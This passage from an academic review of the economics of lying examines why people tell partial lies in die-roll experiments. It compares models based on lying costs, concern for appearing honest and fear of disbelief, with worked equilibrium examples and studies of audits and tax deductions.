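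On this view, everyone's threshold is either zero or too high for any payment to reach, so making honesty more expensive should never change anyone's decision. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested this with 261 people, mostly students at the University of Zurich. Each played a chief executive whose company had earned 31 cents per share when the market expected 35. Announcing 35 was legal under the accounting rules and always paid 1.50 francs. Announcing 31 paid one of five amounts between 0.30 and 1.50 francs, and each participant decided what to announce at each amount. A computer played the market and accepted every announcement, so there was no other person to deceive or harm.

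| Cost of telling the truth (francs) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth (%) | 82.0 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 21.1 |

The share of honest announcements fell by more than half as the cost of honesty rose from 0.30 to 1.20 francs. If people were divided into those who always lie for profit and those who never do, the share would have been the same at every positive cost, so Gibson and colleagues reject the hypothesis of two types.

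A fixed lying cost is consistent with this result as long as thresholds differ between people. If each person lies once the money exceeds her threshold, the table shows how thresholds are distributed. About 30 percent of participants have a threshold between 0 and 0.30 francs, 21 percent between 0.30 and 0.60, 8 percent between 0.60 and 0.90, and 2 percent between 0.90 and 1.20. Another 21 percent would not lie even for 1.20 francs. The remaining 18 percent announced the false figure when it earned them nothing extra, so either they did not mind lying or, as Gibson and colleagues suggest, they preferred it. In *Measuring lying aversion*, Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013) found a similar mixture in a different game. Some people never lied, some always did, and some responded to the incentives.

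Every lie in the chief-executive game was also the same size, 4 cents per share, so the results cannot support a lie-size cost. They may still be a problem for a *fixed* cost, because Gibson and colleagues argue that the discomfort of that one lie changed with the money at stake. A questionnaire had measured, on a scale from 0 to 6, how far participants regarded truthfulness as something they should not trade for money. Participants who scored one point higher were about 17 percentage points more likely to be honest. In Gibson and colleagues' statistical model, this attitude also mattered more when honesty meant giving up more money. A person who strongly values truthfulness might feel worse about lying for 1.20 francs than for 0.30.

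That would mean a person has no fixed threshold, but the evidence for it is fragile. A referee of the paper simulated a population in which 90 percent of people followed fixed thresholds exactly and 10 percent made the opposite choice by mistake. The paper's statistical method could find the same pattern in the simulated data, even though nobody's cost of lying had changed. So fixed thresholds that differ from person to person, with a few errors, can account for the whole experiment. Participants also saw all five payments in one list, which may have prompted some of them to vary their answers.

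### Higher stakes and too many 4s

If people's thresholds fall within the range of the payments, higher payments should lead more people to lie. In the ten-point example, paying 2 euros per point instead of 1 would raise the share of liars from 16 percent to at least 22 percent, because the same draw would leave more to gain. Yet the meta-study found that higher stakes barely change what people report. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, attributed this to a fear of exposure. In an ordinary cheating game, they also found that raising the incentive did not increase lying. They then used a "mind" game, in which participants privately think of a number before rolling a die and report whether the two match, so no evidence of a lie can exist. People lied more in this game, and more still when lying paid more. This response to incentives fits the idea of thresholds, but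 a fixed cost cannot by itself explain why the response was missing in the ordinary game.

The experiment in Stockholm is also slight evidence against a fixed cost of lying. Sellers who needed a bigger lie to earn the same amount seemed to lie a little less often, though this effect was weak.

The excess of second-highest reports is much harder to dismiss. If every liar claims the maximum, the only people who report 4 francs in the Zurich game are those who rolled a 4 and stayed honest. Changing the thresholds only changes how many people who rolled a 4 report a 5, so it can't produce more 4s than honest reporting would. A fixed cost might still describe most liars, and researchers can check this by counting how many liars claim the maximum in observed games. Defenders of the fixed-cost view would still have to explain why the other liars claim 4 francs instead of 5. Abeler and colleagues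 concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, and a claim of 5 may look more like a lie.

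## The view that people pay to look honest

Honest people roll a 5 one time in six, however many others lie, so each liar who claims 5 francs makes that claim weaker evidence of honesty. If most liars claim 5 and few claim 4, someone who wants both the money and to look honest may prefer to claim 4. Wanting to look honest can therefore produce partial lies. On this view, unlike those in the last two sections, how much a person wants to avoid a claim depends on what other people are claiming.

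### The price of suspicion

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel combine the image concern with both direct costs of lying. Let $x$ be the true outcome and $r$ the report, each in euros. A person values a report at

$$
u(r) = r + \alpha P(r) \ \text{ if } r = x, \qquad u(r) = r - t - C(|r - x|) + \alpha P(r) \ \text{ if } r \neq x .
$$

Here $t$ is the fixed lying cost, $C$ is the lie-size cost, and $P(r)$ is the probability an observer assigns to someone who reports $r$ being honest. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much the person cares about looking honest. If $\alpha$ is 6 euros, she would give up 6 euros to have the observer certain that she is honest rather than certain that she is lying. The last term also applies to honest people, because an observer suspects someone who really drew the top number as much as someone who only claims to have drawn it.

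The observer sees the report but not the draw, and works out $P(r)$ with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this game the rule comes down to a fraction:

$$
P(r) = \frac{\text{people who drew } r \text{ and report it}}{\text{everyone who reports } r} .
$$

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked other students to guess what players would report. Those new to the game expected 28 percent 5s and 17 percent 4s. If everyone who rolls a 5 reports it, 16.7 of those 28 percentage points are honest, so $P(5)$ is about 0.60. The same calculation puts $P(4)$ at about 0.98. A liar who believes this and claims 4 instead of 5 loses a franc but gains nearly 0.4 in apparent honesty, which is worthwhile if her $\alpha$ is above roughly 2.60 francs. The guesses of students who had played before imply almost the same threshold.

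If liars report 4 because it looks innocent, the observer has reason to suspect anyone who reports 4. The theory therefore needs an equilibrium in which the observer's suspicions match what people actually do.

### Three outcomes, worked through

Imagine that 600 people each draw a 1, 2 or 3, with equal chances, and receive as many euros as they report. Half of them mind lying so little that any real gain tempts them. The other half never lie. Everyone has an image weight of 6 euros, and the size of a lie makes no difference in itself.

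About 200 people draw each number. Of those who draw a 1, 100 are willing to lie. If they all claimed 3, there would be 300 claims of 3, of which 200 were honest. The claim would be worth 3 + 6 × 2/3 = 7 euros to a liar. A claim of 2 would be above suspicion and worth 2 + 6 = 8 euros, so some liars would switch to it. As they did, 2 would lose credibility and 3 would regain some, until the two claims were equally attractive. If $s$ is the share of the 100 liars who claim 2, that happens when

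$$
2 + 6 \times \frac{200}{200 + 100s} \;=\; 3 + 6 \times \frac{200}{200 + 100(1 - s)} .
$$

The solution is $s \approx 0.242$, so about 24 percent of lies are partial.

| Report | Honest reports | False reports | $P(r)$ | Pay plus image (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.000 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 24.2 | 0.892 | 7.35 |
| 3 | 200 | 75.8 | 0.725 | 7.35 |

Nobody in the table has a reason to change. People who drew a 1 and are willing to lie get the equivalent of 7.35 euros from lying and 7 from telling the truth. People who drew a 2 would gain nothing by claiming 3, so even a tiny dislike of lying keeps them honest. Without the image term, the 100 people willing to lie who drew a 1 and the 100 who drew a 2 would all claim 3. The image concern therefore halves the number of lies and makes some of them smaller.

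If the odds change so that 1 and 2 each come up 45 percent of the time and 3 only 10 percent, 450 of 1,000 people draw a 1, and 225 of these are willing to lie. They have few honest claims of 3 to hide among. If all 225 lied, suspicion would push the value of lying below the 7 euros they get by admitting to a 1. Some therefore stay honest, leaving just enough liars that a false claim is worth exactly 7 euros. That requires $P(2)$ = 5/6 and $P(3)$ = 2/3. With 450 honest claims of 2 and 100 of 3, there is room for 90 false 2s and 50 false 3s. Partial lies are now 64 percent of all lies, and 85 of the 225 people willing to lie tell the truth.

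A direct cost of lying could not have this effect. If someone draws a 1 and cares only about her pay and her own discomfort at lying, the odds of drawing a 3 don't affect her choice. This is partly why Gneezy and his co-authors made the top outcome rare in one of their experiments.

### Liars who spread out

In *Disguising Lies*, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017) work out the equilibrium for any number of equally likely outcomes. They assume that everyone puts the same weight on their image but that the fixed cost of lying differs from person to person. Their formula subtracts a penalty for suspicion instead of adding a reward for apparent honesty, but this doesn't affect what people choose.

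In their equilibrium, liars use every claim from some cut-off up to the maximum. They can't leave a gap, because a claim that no liar made would be fully credible and would pay more than the claims below it. Within this range, each extra euro must reduce credibility by the same amount, $1/\alpha$, or liars would all prefer one claim to another. More liars must therefore choose the higher claims, and the top claim is always the most common. People who draw a number in the range report it honestly, while those who draw a lower number lie if their fixed cost of lying is less than what they would gain.

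Khalmetski and Sliwka point out that individual liars need not randomize, because the same pattern of reports arises if some always claim 4 and others always claim 5. A small piece of evidence from Zurich suggests that the two groups are much alike. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, notes that when students there came back for a second session, those who had first claimed 4 and those who had first claimed 5 made indistinguishable reports. If the students who claimed 4 had been more scrupulous liars, one would expect them to have claimed less the second time too.

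In the model, a stronger concern for looking honest and a higher fixed cost of lying both reduce the number of lies. The image concern spreads the remaining lies over more numbers, while the fixed cost confines them to a narrower range, because the top claim is more believable when fewer people lie. If people care enormously about looking honest, very few lie, but any claim except the lowest could be false. An observer who must be certain before acting is then worse off than if people cared less about looking honest.

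Khalmetski and Sliwka also added a lie-size cost that rises by the same amount with each point, and the kind of equilibrium did not change. A cost of half a euro per point, for example, has the same effect on reports as doubling both the fixed cost and the image weight. Researchers therefore can't tell from reports in an unobserved game whether such a cost exists. The proof does not cover costs that rise by more with each additional point, which can produce partial lies by themselves.

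Like a model with only a fixed cost of lying, this model has trouble explaining why higher stakes have such a weak effect. In the model, tripling the pay is equivalent to cutting both the image weight and the lying cost to a third, so more people should lie. Khalmetski and Sliwka suggest that each point of exaggeration may feel worse when it brings in more money, which could cancel the effect. Their model makes no firm prediction about whether higher pay makes partial lies more common. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments, the share of students claiming the second-highest amount rose from 17.7 to 27.5 percent.

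### Disliking the amount one seems to have stolen

In the model above, a suspected lie damages a person's image equally whether others think she added 1 franc or 5. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016; journal version 2018), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, instead assume that the larger the amount others think a person has cheated by, the more she dislikes it. They also leave out any direct cost of lying, so concern for appearances is the only thing that deters people from lying.

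If $r$ is the report and $x$ the unknown true outcome, both in francs, a person values the report at

$$
r - \theta \times \text{E}\big[\max(r - x,\, 0) \mid r\big] ,
$$

where the expectation is the observer's average estimate of the overclaim and $\theta$ is how much she minds each franc of it. Suppose $\theta$ is 3. In the equilibrium that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg favour, nobody under-reports, and anyone who rolled less than 5 francs falsely claims 5 a quarter of the time. For every honest claim of 5 there are then 1.25 false ones, spread evenly over the five lower rolls. The average suspected overclaim works out at 1.67 francs, which at 3 francs of discomfort for each comes to 5 francs. The shame exactly cancels the pay. The same is true of every other claim.

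Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg call their predictions "eerily similar" to the Zurich data. The next table compares these predictions with those of Khalmetski and Sliwka, who chose an image weight of 3.65 francs and a spread of lying costs to fit the data as closely as possible.

| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich students (%) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 27 | 35 |
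| Fixed cost plus image (%) | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 23 | 36 |
| Dislike of perceived cheating (%) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 18 | 27 | 38 |

Both models predict more 4s than honest reporting would give, and even more 5s. The second does so with one adjustable number and no differences between people, but it predicts only about 7 reports of zero among the 389 students, when there were 25. A more informative test of the first model is to compare it with Khalmetski and Sliwka's fit using a fixed cost alone, which had an average squared error more than four times as large because it could not produce the extra 4s.

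The model of perceived cheating directly predicts the weak effect of stakes, which is harder to explain with the other models. The model measures shame in money, so doubling the payments doubles both the temptation and the shame, and people should behave exactly as before.

This view's weakness is that the same preferences are compatible with very different behavior. With $\theta$ at 3, everyone might claim 0, as long as observers would assume that anyone claiming more had rolled a 0. In other equilibria, people who rolled well often report a 0 and some of those who rolled a 0 claim more. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg prefer the equilibrium in the table because it involves no downward lies and works for any number of outcomes, which is reasonable but is a judgement about plausibility. Even in that equilibrium, everyone is indifferent between all six claims, so the preferences of a student who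 rolled a 5 give her no reason to report it rather than another number.

Any image model also has to account for the envelope experiment, in which anonymity made no clear difference to how many Zurich students took 4 francs. If people hold back to impress an audience, removing the audience should have changed that number. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that people may be their own audience, and may dislike acting in a way that would look like cheating if anyone were watching. They see this as one way of making the theory of self-concept maintenance precise. Their reply reconciles the image concern with the result, but it also means that finding no effect of anonymity can no longer count as evidence against the theory.

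### What a lie reveals about character

People sometimes care more about what sort of person others think they are than about whether others suspect them of a lie. Fries gives the example of a professor who gets messages on the day of an exam from students saying they are sick. Some are sick, some are well but have a family emergency, and some are shirking. The last two groups are both lying, but lying in an emergency takes less dishonesty, so those students are on average more honest than the shirkers. The professor can't tell the groups apart. If she knows that emergencies are common, she will think better of anyone who writes to her, even though the message may be false.

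In Fries's model each person has a fixed lying cost, which is also the measure of her character, and she wants observers to think it is high. A claim can damage her image in two ways. It may be likely to be a lie, and the people who tell that lie may be particularly dishonest. With only two outcomes, the damage from making the high claim instead of the low one is

$$
\frac{1 - P}{1 - p} \times (M_{\text{honest}} - M_{\text{liar}}) ,
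$$

where $p$ is the prior probability of the high outcome, $P$ is the probability that the high claim is honest, and the two $M$s are the average lying costs of people who admit to the low outcome and of people who lie about it. Suppose a coin decides, and half of those who toss the losing side lie. Two thirds of the winning claims are then honest. If the honest losers have an average lying cost of 6 euros and the liars 1 euro, the damage is (1/3) / (1/2) × 5, or about 3.33 euros' worth of lying cost in the observer's estimate. She then multiplies this by how much she cares about her reputation.

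Partial lies arise for the same reason as before. Liars pick at random from the same set of claims, so people who falsely claim a 4 are no better than people who falsely claim a 5. A 4 looks better only because a larger share of 4s are true. The models differ in what they predict when people with exceptionally high lying costs join the group. If people only want to avoid suspicion of a lie, the newcomers make top claims more believable, so others lie more. In Fries's model, the newcomers also raise the standing of anyone who admits to a bad draw, which makes lying more shameful by comparison, so others lie less. Making the worst outcome more common can also have opposite effects. It leaves fewer honest claims for liars to hide among, but more of the liars were strongly tempted, which reflects less badly on them.

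There is some evidence for each mechanism. In an experiment by Feess and Kerzenmacher (2018), which Fries cites, only some of the people who tossed the losing side of a virtual coin had the chance to lie. When more of them had the chance, a smaller proportion of those who could lie did so. We would expect this if people worry about whether others will believe the claim. Bašić and Quercia (2022) found that observers had less general trust in people who reported high die rolls and were less willing to lend them money or employ them, so a high claim seems to affect judgements of character.

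Experiments that tell people how often others lie are harder to interpret. If people cared only about avoiding suspicion, those who learned that lying was more common than they thought should lie less, because their own claims would be less believable. According to Fries, lying usually doesn't change on average, but people who had underestimated it become more likely to lie and people who had overestimated it become less likely to. This is consistent with his model, because a lie is weaker evidence about a person's character when lying is common. But he concedes that it is hard to imagine a result from such an experiment that would refute his model, and people who underestimate lying may differ from the rest in other ways.

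### Why looking honest is not enough

If people cared only about money and image, a student who rolled a 0 would rank the six claims in the same order as a student who rolled a 5. Honest reports of bad rolls would then be hard to explain.

Suppose that liars in Zurich claim only 4 or 5 francs, and that either claim is worth about 3.05 francs to them after allowing for suspicion, which is roughly the value in the best-fitting version of Khalmetski and Sliwka's model. Reporting 3 francs brings no suspicion, so it is worth 3 francs, and reporting 0 is worth nothing. Without a direct cost of lying, every student whose roll paid 3 francs or less would prefer to lie, and nobody would report those amounts. In fact, 38 percent of the students reported 3 francs or less.

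A stronger image concern would not explain the Zurich results. It could make false claims unattractive enough that some people preferred to admit to a 0, but only if liars also spread out over the 1s, 2s and 3s. Those claims would then be more common than under honest reporting, and in Zurich they were less common. Khalmetski and Sliwka prove more generally that, as fixed lying costs shrink to nothing, either reports of the lowest number disappear or liars over-report every number above it. Several numbers can be under-reported but still sometimes reported only if people differ in how much they mind lying itself. Differences in how much they care about looking honest are not enough, because two people who care equally but roll different numbers would still want to make the same claim.

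Abeler and colleagues reached the same conclusion after comparing a wide range of explanations and running new experiments to distinguish them. In a 2016 version of their paper, they write that none of the most popular explanations fits the data alone. Fries reports that two models passed every test in the final version. Both include a direct cost of lying. One adds a concern about being suspected of a lie, and the other adds a concern about seeming to be a dishonest person.

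Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model is a partial exception to the argument about low rolls. In it, people may report a 0 even though there is no direct cost of lying, but only because they are indifferent between all the claims, and the model predicts too few zeros. It also implies that people would be either fully honest or fully selfish if the audience could see the true roll, which researchers can test by varying what the experimenter sees.

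### Giving up money to look honest

If people value an honest appearance for itself, some should pay for it even when they have no lie to hide, and others should protect it while they cheat. *Honest Lies* found something like the second case in a two-stage experiment. Participants first predicted the outcomes of die rolls and then reported the rolls themselves. They earned more the better the two matched, under a payment rule that rewards people for stating the odds as they really see them. Anyone who planned to cheat could have predicted one number with certainty and then reported that number. Few people biased their predictions like this, though many clearly lied about the rolls. The experimenters concluded that 95 percent gave up money to keep an honest appearance. That figure may be too high, because it would also include anyone who never thought of the strategy.

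Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020), in *Lying to appear honest*, studied people whose luck was so good that the truth seemed suspicious. In four studies, they described real-world situations to lawyers, university students and online participants, and asked what they would report. People said they would understate an extremely favourable outcome to avoid looking dishonest. No money depended on these answers, and in working life a person might understate for practical reasons, such as keeping a client. Three further studies used a game of chance with cash prizes. Participants who privately received a very large number of wins reported fewer than they had, and so gave up money by lying. Two final studies found that the worry was justified, since other people do suspect those who report such luck of exaggerating.

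Modesty or a dislike of taking too much could also lead people to hide good luck. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* describes a die-roll study with 3,137 participants, who had also taken a test of Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. The average report was 3.76, above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so some participants were inflating their rolls. But the tenth of participants who scored highest on the trait reported a 6, which paid the most, an estimated 28 percent less often than honest rolling would produce, with a margin of error from 4 to 48 percent. They reported too many 3s and 4s, the numbers that came closest to sharing the money equally, so they may have wanted to be fair more than they wanted to look honest. The same may be true of the nuns in a 2013 study by Utikal and Fischbacher, which Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg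 mention, because none of them claimed either of the two best-paid numbers.

In Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, nobody under-reports. Suppose a person who drew a 5 claimed 4, accepting less money and the discomfort of lying. Then 4 must be the better claim even before counting the cost of lying, so every liar would also prefer it to 5. No liar would then claim 5, so that claim would be completely credible and she would have no reason to avoid it. Fries gets the same result as long as all liars choose among the available claims in the same way. If people with higher lying costs can choose different claims from the rest, some of his equilibria do include downward lies. Several of the equilibria in Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model also include them.

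The proof assumes that everyone cares equally about image, which is convenient but not very likely. Take the first three-outcome example and add one person who minds lying very little but has an image weight of 8 euros instead of 6. She draws a 3. Reporting it honestly is worth 3 + 8 × 0.725 = 8.80 euros to her, because 76 liars have also reported a 3. Reporting a 2 is worth 2 + 8 × 0.892 = 9.14 euros, and reporting a 1 is worth 9. She therefore reports a 2, giving up a euro to avoid being wrongly suspected of lying. A model that lets image weights vary can therefore include both liars who stop at the second-best claim and people who draw the best outcome but report the second-best.

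## The view that people choose a claim that will be believed

Suppose a thief steals a man's laptop, worth 800 euros, and the man tells his insurer it was worth 1,200. He has no qualms about cheating insurers and does not care what the claims handler thinks of him. He would happily claim 5,000 euros, but the insurer would then ask for a receipt and might refuse to pay anything, so he expects to get more by claiming 1,200.

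The laptop's owner has a plausibility concern. Someone with an image concern would give up money to look honest to a stranger who can do nothing to her, but he would not. If the insurer had to pay every claim in full, he would claim as much as the policy allowed, however obvious the lie. A plausibility concern can therefore lead people to tell partial lies even if they don't care about being honest or about looking honest for its own sake, provided that disbelief has consequences and a bigger claim makes those consequences sufficiently more likely.

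### When a smaller lie earns more

Suppose a woman can inflate a claim by anything up to 10 euros. If she adds $x$ euros, a checker catches her with probability $x/10$. She then loses the $x$ euros and pays a fine of 2 euros. On average the lie earns her

$$
\left(1 - \frac{x}{10}\right)x - \frac{x}{10} \times 2 \;=\; 0.8x - 0.1x^2 ,
$$

which is highest when $x$ is 4. If the checker instead catches 30 percent of lies whatever their size, the average gain is $0.7x - 0.6$, which keeps rising.

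| Amount added (euros) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, risk rises with the lie | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Average gain, constant 30% risk | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.90 | 3.60 | 5.00 | 6.40 |

If the risk rises with the size of the lie, adding the fifth euro lowers her average earnings because it also makes her more likely to lose the first four. A constant risk can deter her from lying at all, but if she does lie, adding all 10 euros is no riskier than adding one, so she has no reason to tell a smaller lie if she cares only about her average earnings.

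The risk of detection also has to rise fast enough with the size of the lie. If each added euro made detection only 4 percentage points more likely, the largest lie would carry a 40 percent risk and still be the best choice. The fine matters less. Without it, she would add 5 euros instead of 4, because the risk of losing the gain would still keep her from adding more.

This may help explain why higher stakes barely change what people report. If each point pays 2 euros instead of 1 and the fine stays the same, the best exaggeration rises only from 4 points to 4.5. The best exaggeration stays below 5 however much a point pays, because higher pay also raises the amount she could lose, whereas a fixed lying cost sets no such limit.

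In this example the risk depends on the size of the lie, which makes sense if the checker looks for evidence of the truth. A listener who has no idea of the truth can react only to the claim. Suppose this listener exposes a false claim of $r$ euros with probability $r/10$. The best claim is then 4 for someone whose true amount is 0, and 5 for someone whose true amount is 2. If the true amount is 4, the best false claim is 6, but it earns 40 cents less on average than honesty. Claims still depend a little on the truth, but much less than under the squared lie-size cost, where every liar adds the same number of points unless the maximum claim prevents it.

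### Listeners who can detect lies

The checker's behavior is fixed in the calculation. Game theorists have studied what happens when the listener chooses how to respond, knowing that people may lie.

In *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, Dziuda and Salas (2018) studied a sender who always wants the receiver to think her number is higher and whose lies the receiver detects with a fixed probability. In a simplified version, people sell cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A buyer pays 1 euro for each point of quality he expects, and he detects half of all lies. In equilibrium, sellers with cars below 40 lie and claim something between 60 and 100, while everyone else tells the truth. When the buyer detects a lie, he knows only that the car is below 40, so he pays 20 euros. When he hears a claim above 60 and detects no lie, he pays 60 euros, because the seller may be an undetected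 liar. A liar receives 40 euros on average, so sellers with cars above 40 gain nothing by lying.

Like liars who care about their image, these liars spread out over several claims, but they do so because the buyer's doubt lowers the price. Every claim from 60 to 100 fetches the same amount. More liars choose claims near the top of that range, and the average false claim is about 87. At 100 there are two false claims for every true one. The buyer is equally likely to detect any lie, but when he detects none, he is more suspicious of higher claims.

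*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* models a receiver who decides whether to pay to inspect a claim. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with the highest numbers make precise, true claims and senders with the lowest numbers imitate them, so the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects. Liars in this model therefore claim numbers in the top range, while other senders avoid inspection by being vague, which the die-roll task does not allow.

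The sender in Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* (2019) has a more modest aim. She wants the receiver to act as if her number were slightly higher than it is, while he wants to act on the true number. Suppose that numbers run from 0 to 100, that she wants him to act on a number 10 points above hers, and that her loss is the square of his distance from that target. If her number is 50 and she says so, he is 10 points off and her loss is 100. If she claims 60 and he doesn't detect the lie, her loss is 0. But if he detects it, he might act as if her number were 0, which is 60 points off and gives her a loss of 3,600. With a 30 percent chance of detection, her average loss from lying is 1,080, so she is better off telling the truth.

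A receiver who misses most lies can still keep every sender honest by acting as if the number were very low when he catches a false high claim, and very high when he catches a false low one. Balbuzanov proves that full honesty is possible for some detection probabilities below one half, provided the two sides' aims are not too far apart.

Better lie detection does not always make senders more honest. Suppose the receiver detects 99 percent of lies and, when he catches a false claim of 15, acts as if the number were 100. A sender whose number is 90 wants him to act that way, so she can claim 15 and rely on him to catch her. Her average loss is about 72, compared with 100 if she tells the truth. When senders must state an exact number, full honesty is possible at a range of intermediate detection probabilities and when detection is certain, but not when it is almost certain. If they can make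 vague claims, full honesty is possible whenever the detection probability is high enough.

In the honest equilibrium, detection deters lying altogether rather than just limiting the size of lies, so nobody tells even a partial lie. No fine is needed, because the receiver only has to choose an action the liar dislikes. Balbuzanov notes that his model can be seen as deriving a cost of lying from detection. In a negotiation or a sales pitch, an apparent lie-size cost may therefore be a concern about plausibility.

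### Audits, fines and the safe amount

In *Income Tax Evasion*, Allingham and Sandmo (1972) worked out how much income a taxpayer should hide when the tax office may audit her and charge a penalty on whatever she hid. Suppose she earns 100 euros, the tax rate is 30 percent, the penalty rate is 60 percent and the office audits 40 percent of taxpayers at random. Each euro she hides saves her 30 cents in tax and costs her 24 cents in expected penalties. If she cares only about her average income, she hides all 100 euros.

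Most people dislike risk, however, and this can make them stop short of the largest lie even when the chance of an audit is constant. If a given percentage change in her income always matters equally to her, she hides only about 47 euros, because each further euro widens the gap between what she keeps if she escapes an audit and what she keeps if she does not. Risk aversion has this effect here because the penalty grows with the amount hidden and a large part of her income is at stake. It could hardly explain why a student in Zurich would claim four francs instead of five.

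Allingham and Sandmo also considered the case where the chance of an audit depends on the income a person declares. A tax office that knows what dentists usually earn has good reason to investigate a dentist who declares far less. Because her chance of an audit rises as she declares less, she may hide only part of her income even if she does not mind risk.

Australian tax returns show how claims can cluster at the largest amount that needs no proof. Without written evidence, employees could deduct up to 150 Australian dollars for washing their work clothes. In 2018 the Australian Taxation Office announced that about six million people had claimed for work clothing and laundry in the previous year, totalling nearly 1.8 billion dollars. Around a quarter of the claims were for exactly 150 dollars, though real laundry costs would rarely come to exactly that amount. The office worried that people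 saw the 150 dollars as a standard deduction or a safe amount, even if they had no right to claim anything.

Not everyone in that quarter was lying. Some had probably spent more but had no receipts, and others may have sincerely believed that the rules entitled them to 150 dollars. But a wish to avoid questions gives people a reason to choose 150 over 140 or 170, since 150 dollars was the most they could claim without producing records. Neither a lie-size cost nor a fixed lying cost gives them a reason to choose that particular amount.

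The risk of an audit can also affect who lies. For *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, Konrad, Lohse and Qari filmed people reporting income in a tax experiment. Those who under-reported faced a known chance of an audit, which would always detect the lie and lead to a fine. Students who watched the films made 9,240 judgements about who was lying. They identified liars less than half the time, and did worse when the tax experiment had put more pressure on poor liars to stay honest. Konrad and colleagues conclude that only people who were good at deceiving chose to under-report. People with the same morals can therefore claim different amounts, because a claim that is safe for a convincing liar may be too risky for a nervous one.

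### What people do when disbelief has a price

In an experiment in *Nudging enforcers*, participants reported a die roll and could then revise their report under the threat of punishment from other people. The first reports were on average about 29 percent higher than the true rolls. The revised reports were on average 0.44 points lower than the first ones but still about 0.46 points above the truth, so the threat removed roughly half of the exaggeration. This shows that consequences matter, but we can't tell from averages how individual liars changed their reports. Many may have made smaller claims, as they would if they were concerned about plausibility, or half may have become honest while the rest changed nothing.

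In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval had participants play a repeated game in which one side had private information. The other side could discover some lies afterwards, but other lies remained deniable. When participants had a reputation to protect, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. We would expect this from people who fear the consequences of exposure, but people who simply wanted to look honest would probably do the same.

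This view has difficulty explaining behavior in the ordinary die-roll task, where participants face no penalty if they are disbelieved. Wanting to be believed gives them no reason to claim 4 francs instead of 5 unless they fear exposure anyway. *Incentives and cheating* points out that the instructions for such a task never mention lying as an option, so participants may worry about what would happen if they lied, or suspect that the experimenter can secretly find out what they rolled. In experiments where one player sends another a message, by contrast, the rules offer a false message as a choice and spell out its consequences.

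People might also hold back out of habit. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* presents die-roll behavior as part of a wider tendency to appear worth cooperating with. It argues that people usually report credible results close to the truth, and that others hardly notice cheating within plausible limits. Outside the laboratory, a person who makes implausible claims loses partners, customers and loans, so a cautious habit would serve her well and might persist in a room where nobody can punish her. But if she keeps to believable claims even when she knows that disbelief will have no consequences for her, she has an image concern and is not trying to avoid consequences now, though they may explain where that concern came from.

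### Lies too small to bother with

A concern for plausibility explains why people avoid large lies, but not why they would avoid small ones. In the first row of gains above, adding the first euro is the safest lie. Shalvi, Handgraaf and De Dreu (2011), in *Ethical manoeuvring*, found that people avoid both large and small lies. Their participants rolled a die under a cup and reported the result anonymously for money. They also had a walk-away value, with which they could compare the gain from a lie. They did not over-report the highest outcome and avoided minor lies that would have earned little. They over-reported intermediate outcomes when these paid substantially more than the walk-away value.

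Shalvi, Handgraaf and De Dreu took this as support for Mazar and her co-authors' theory of self-concept maintenance. But in that theory minor cheating causes almost no discomfort, so it does not easily explain why people would avoid the smallest lies. A fixed lying cost does, because a gain of a few cents does not make up for having lied at all. Explaining why people also avoid the highest claim would then require a second cost that rises with the claim. That cost could come from their own discomfort, concern for their image or fear of not being believed.

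Fear of exposure could explain both results if even the smallest lie carried some risk. Suppose every lie has a 10 percent chance of being detected, on top of the earlier example's 10 percentage points for each added euro. The best lie is then 3.50 euros, and a 25-cent lie loses money on average. But in an anonymous experiment with a hidden die, participants would have had to imagine that risk.

### Who needs the excuse?

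If people choose claims that others will believe, an excuse that no one else hears should not affect what they report. Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011), in *Justified ethicality*, gave some participants such an excuse. The researchers let these participants roll the die three times, supposedly to check that it was fair, but told them that only the first roll counted. Their reports looked as if they had claimed the highest of their three rolls, and they lied more than people who could see only one roll.

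Someone who always reports the best of three rolls claims a 6 about 42 percent of the time and a 5 about 28 percent. Such people add to the excess of second-highest reports, even though they never reject a 6 as too suspicious. However, the best-of-three pattern matches reports only at the group level, and other mixtures of honest people and liars could produce a similar pattern.

The extra rolls should not make a reported 6 more believable to a listener. A listener who knew about them would have more reason to doubt it, because 42 percent of participants would have seen a 6 on at least one roll, while only one in six would have rolled it first. The extra rolls seem to help the liar justify the lie to himself. Shalvi, Dana and colleagues also found that people considered a lie less unethical when a later, uncounted roll had shown the number the liar wanted. They suggest that people value justifications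 that let them lie for money and still feel honest.

Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues describe participants who keep rolling until an acceptable number appears. Making up a number would take less effort and give the experimenter the same report, so these participants apparently want to have seen the number they claim.

It is less clear why the extra rolls have an effect. Bassarak et al. (2017) point out that participants in the earlier work both saw the desirable numbers and produced them by rolling. Seeing a 6 might be enough to ease a person's conscience, or she might need to feel that the roll was her own.

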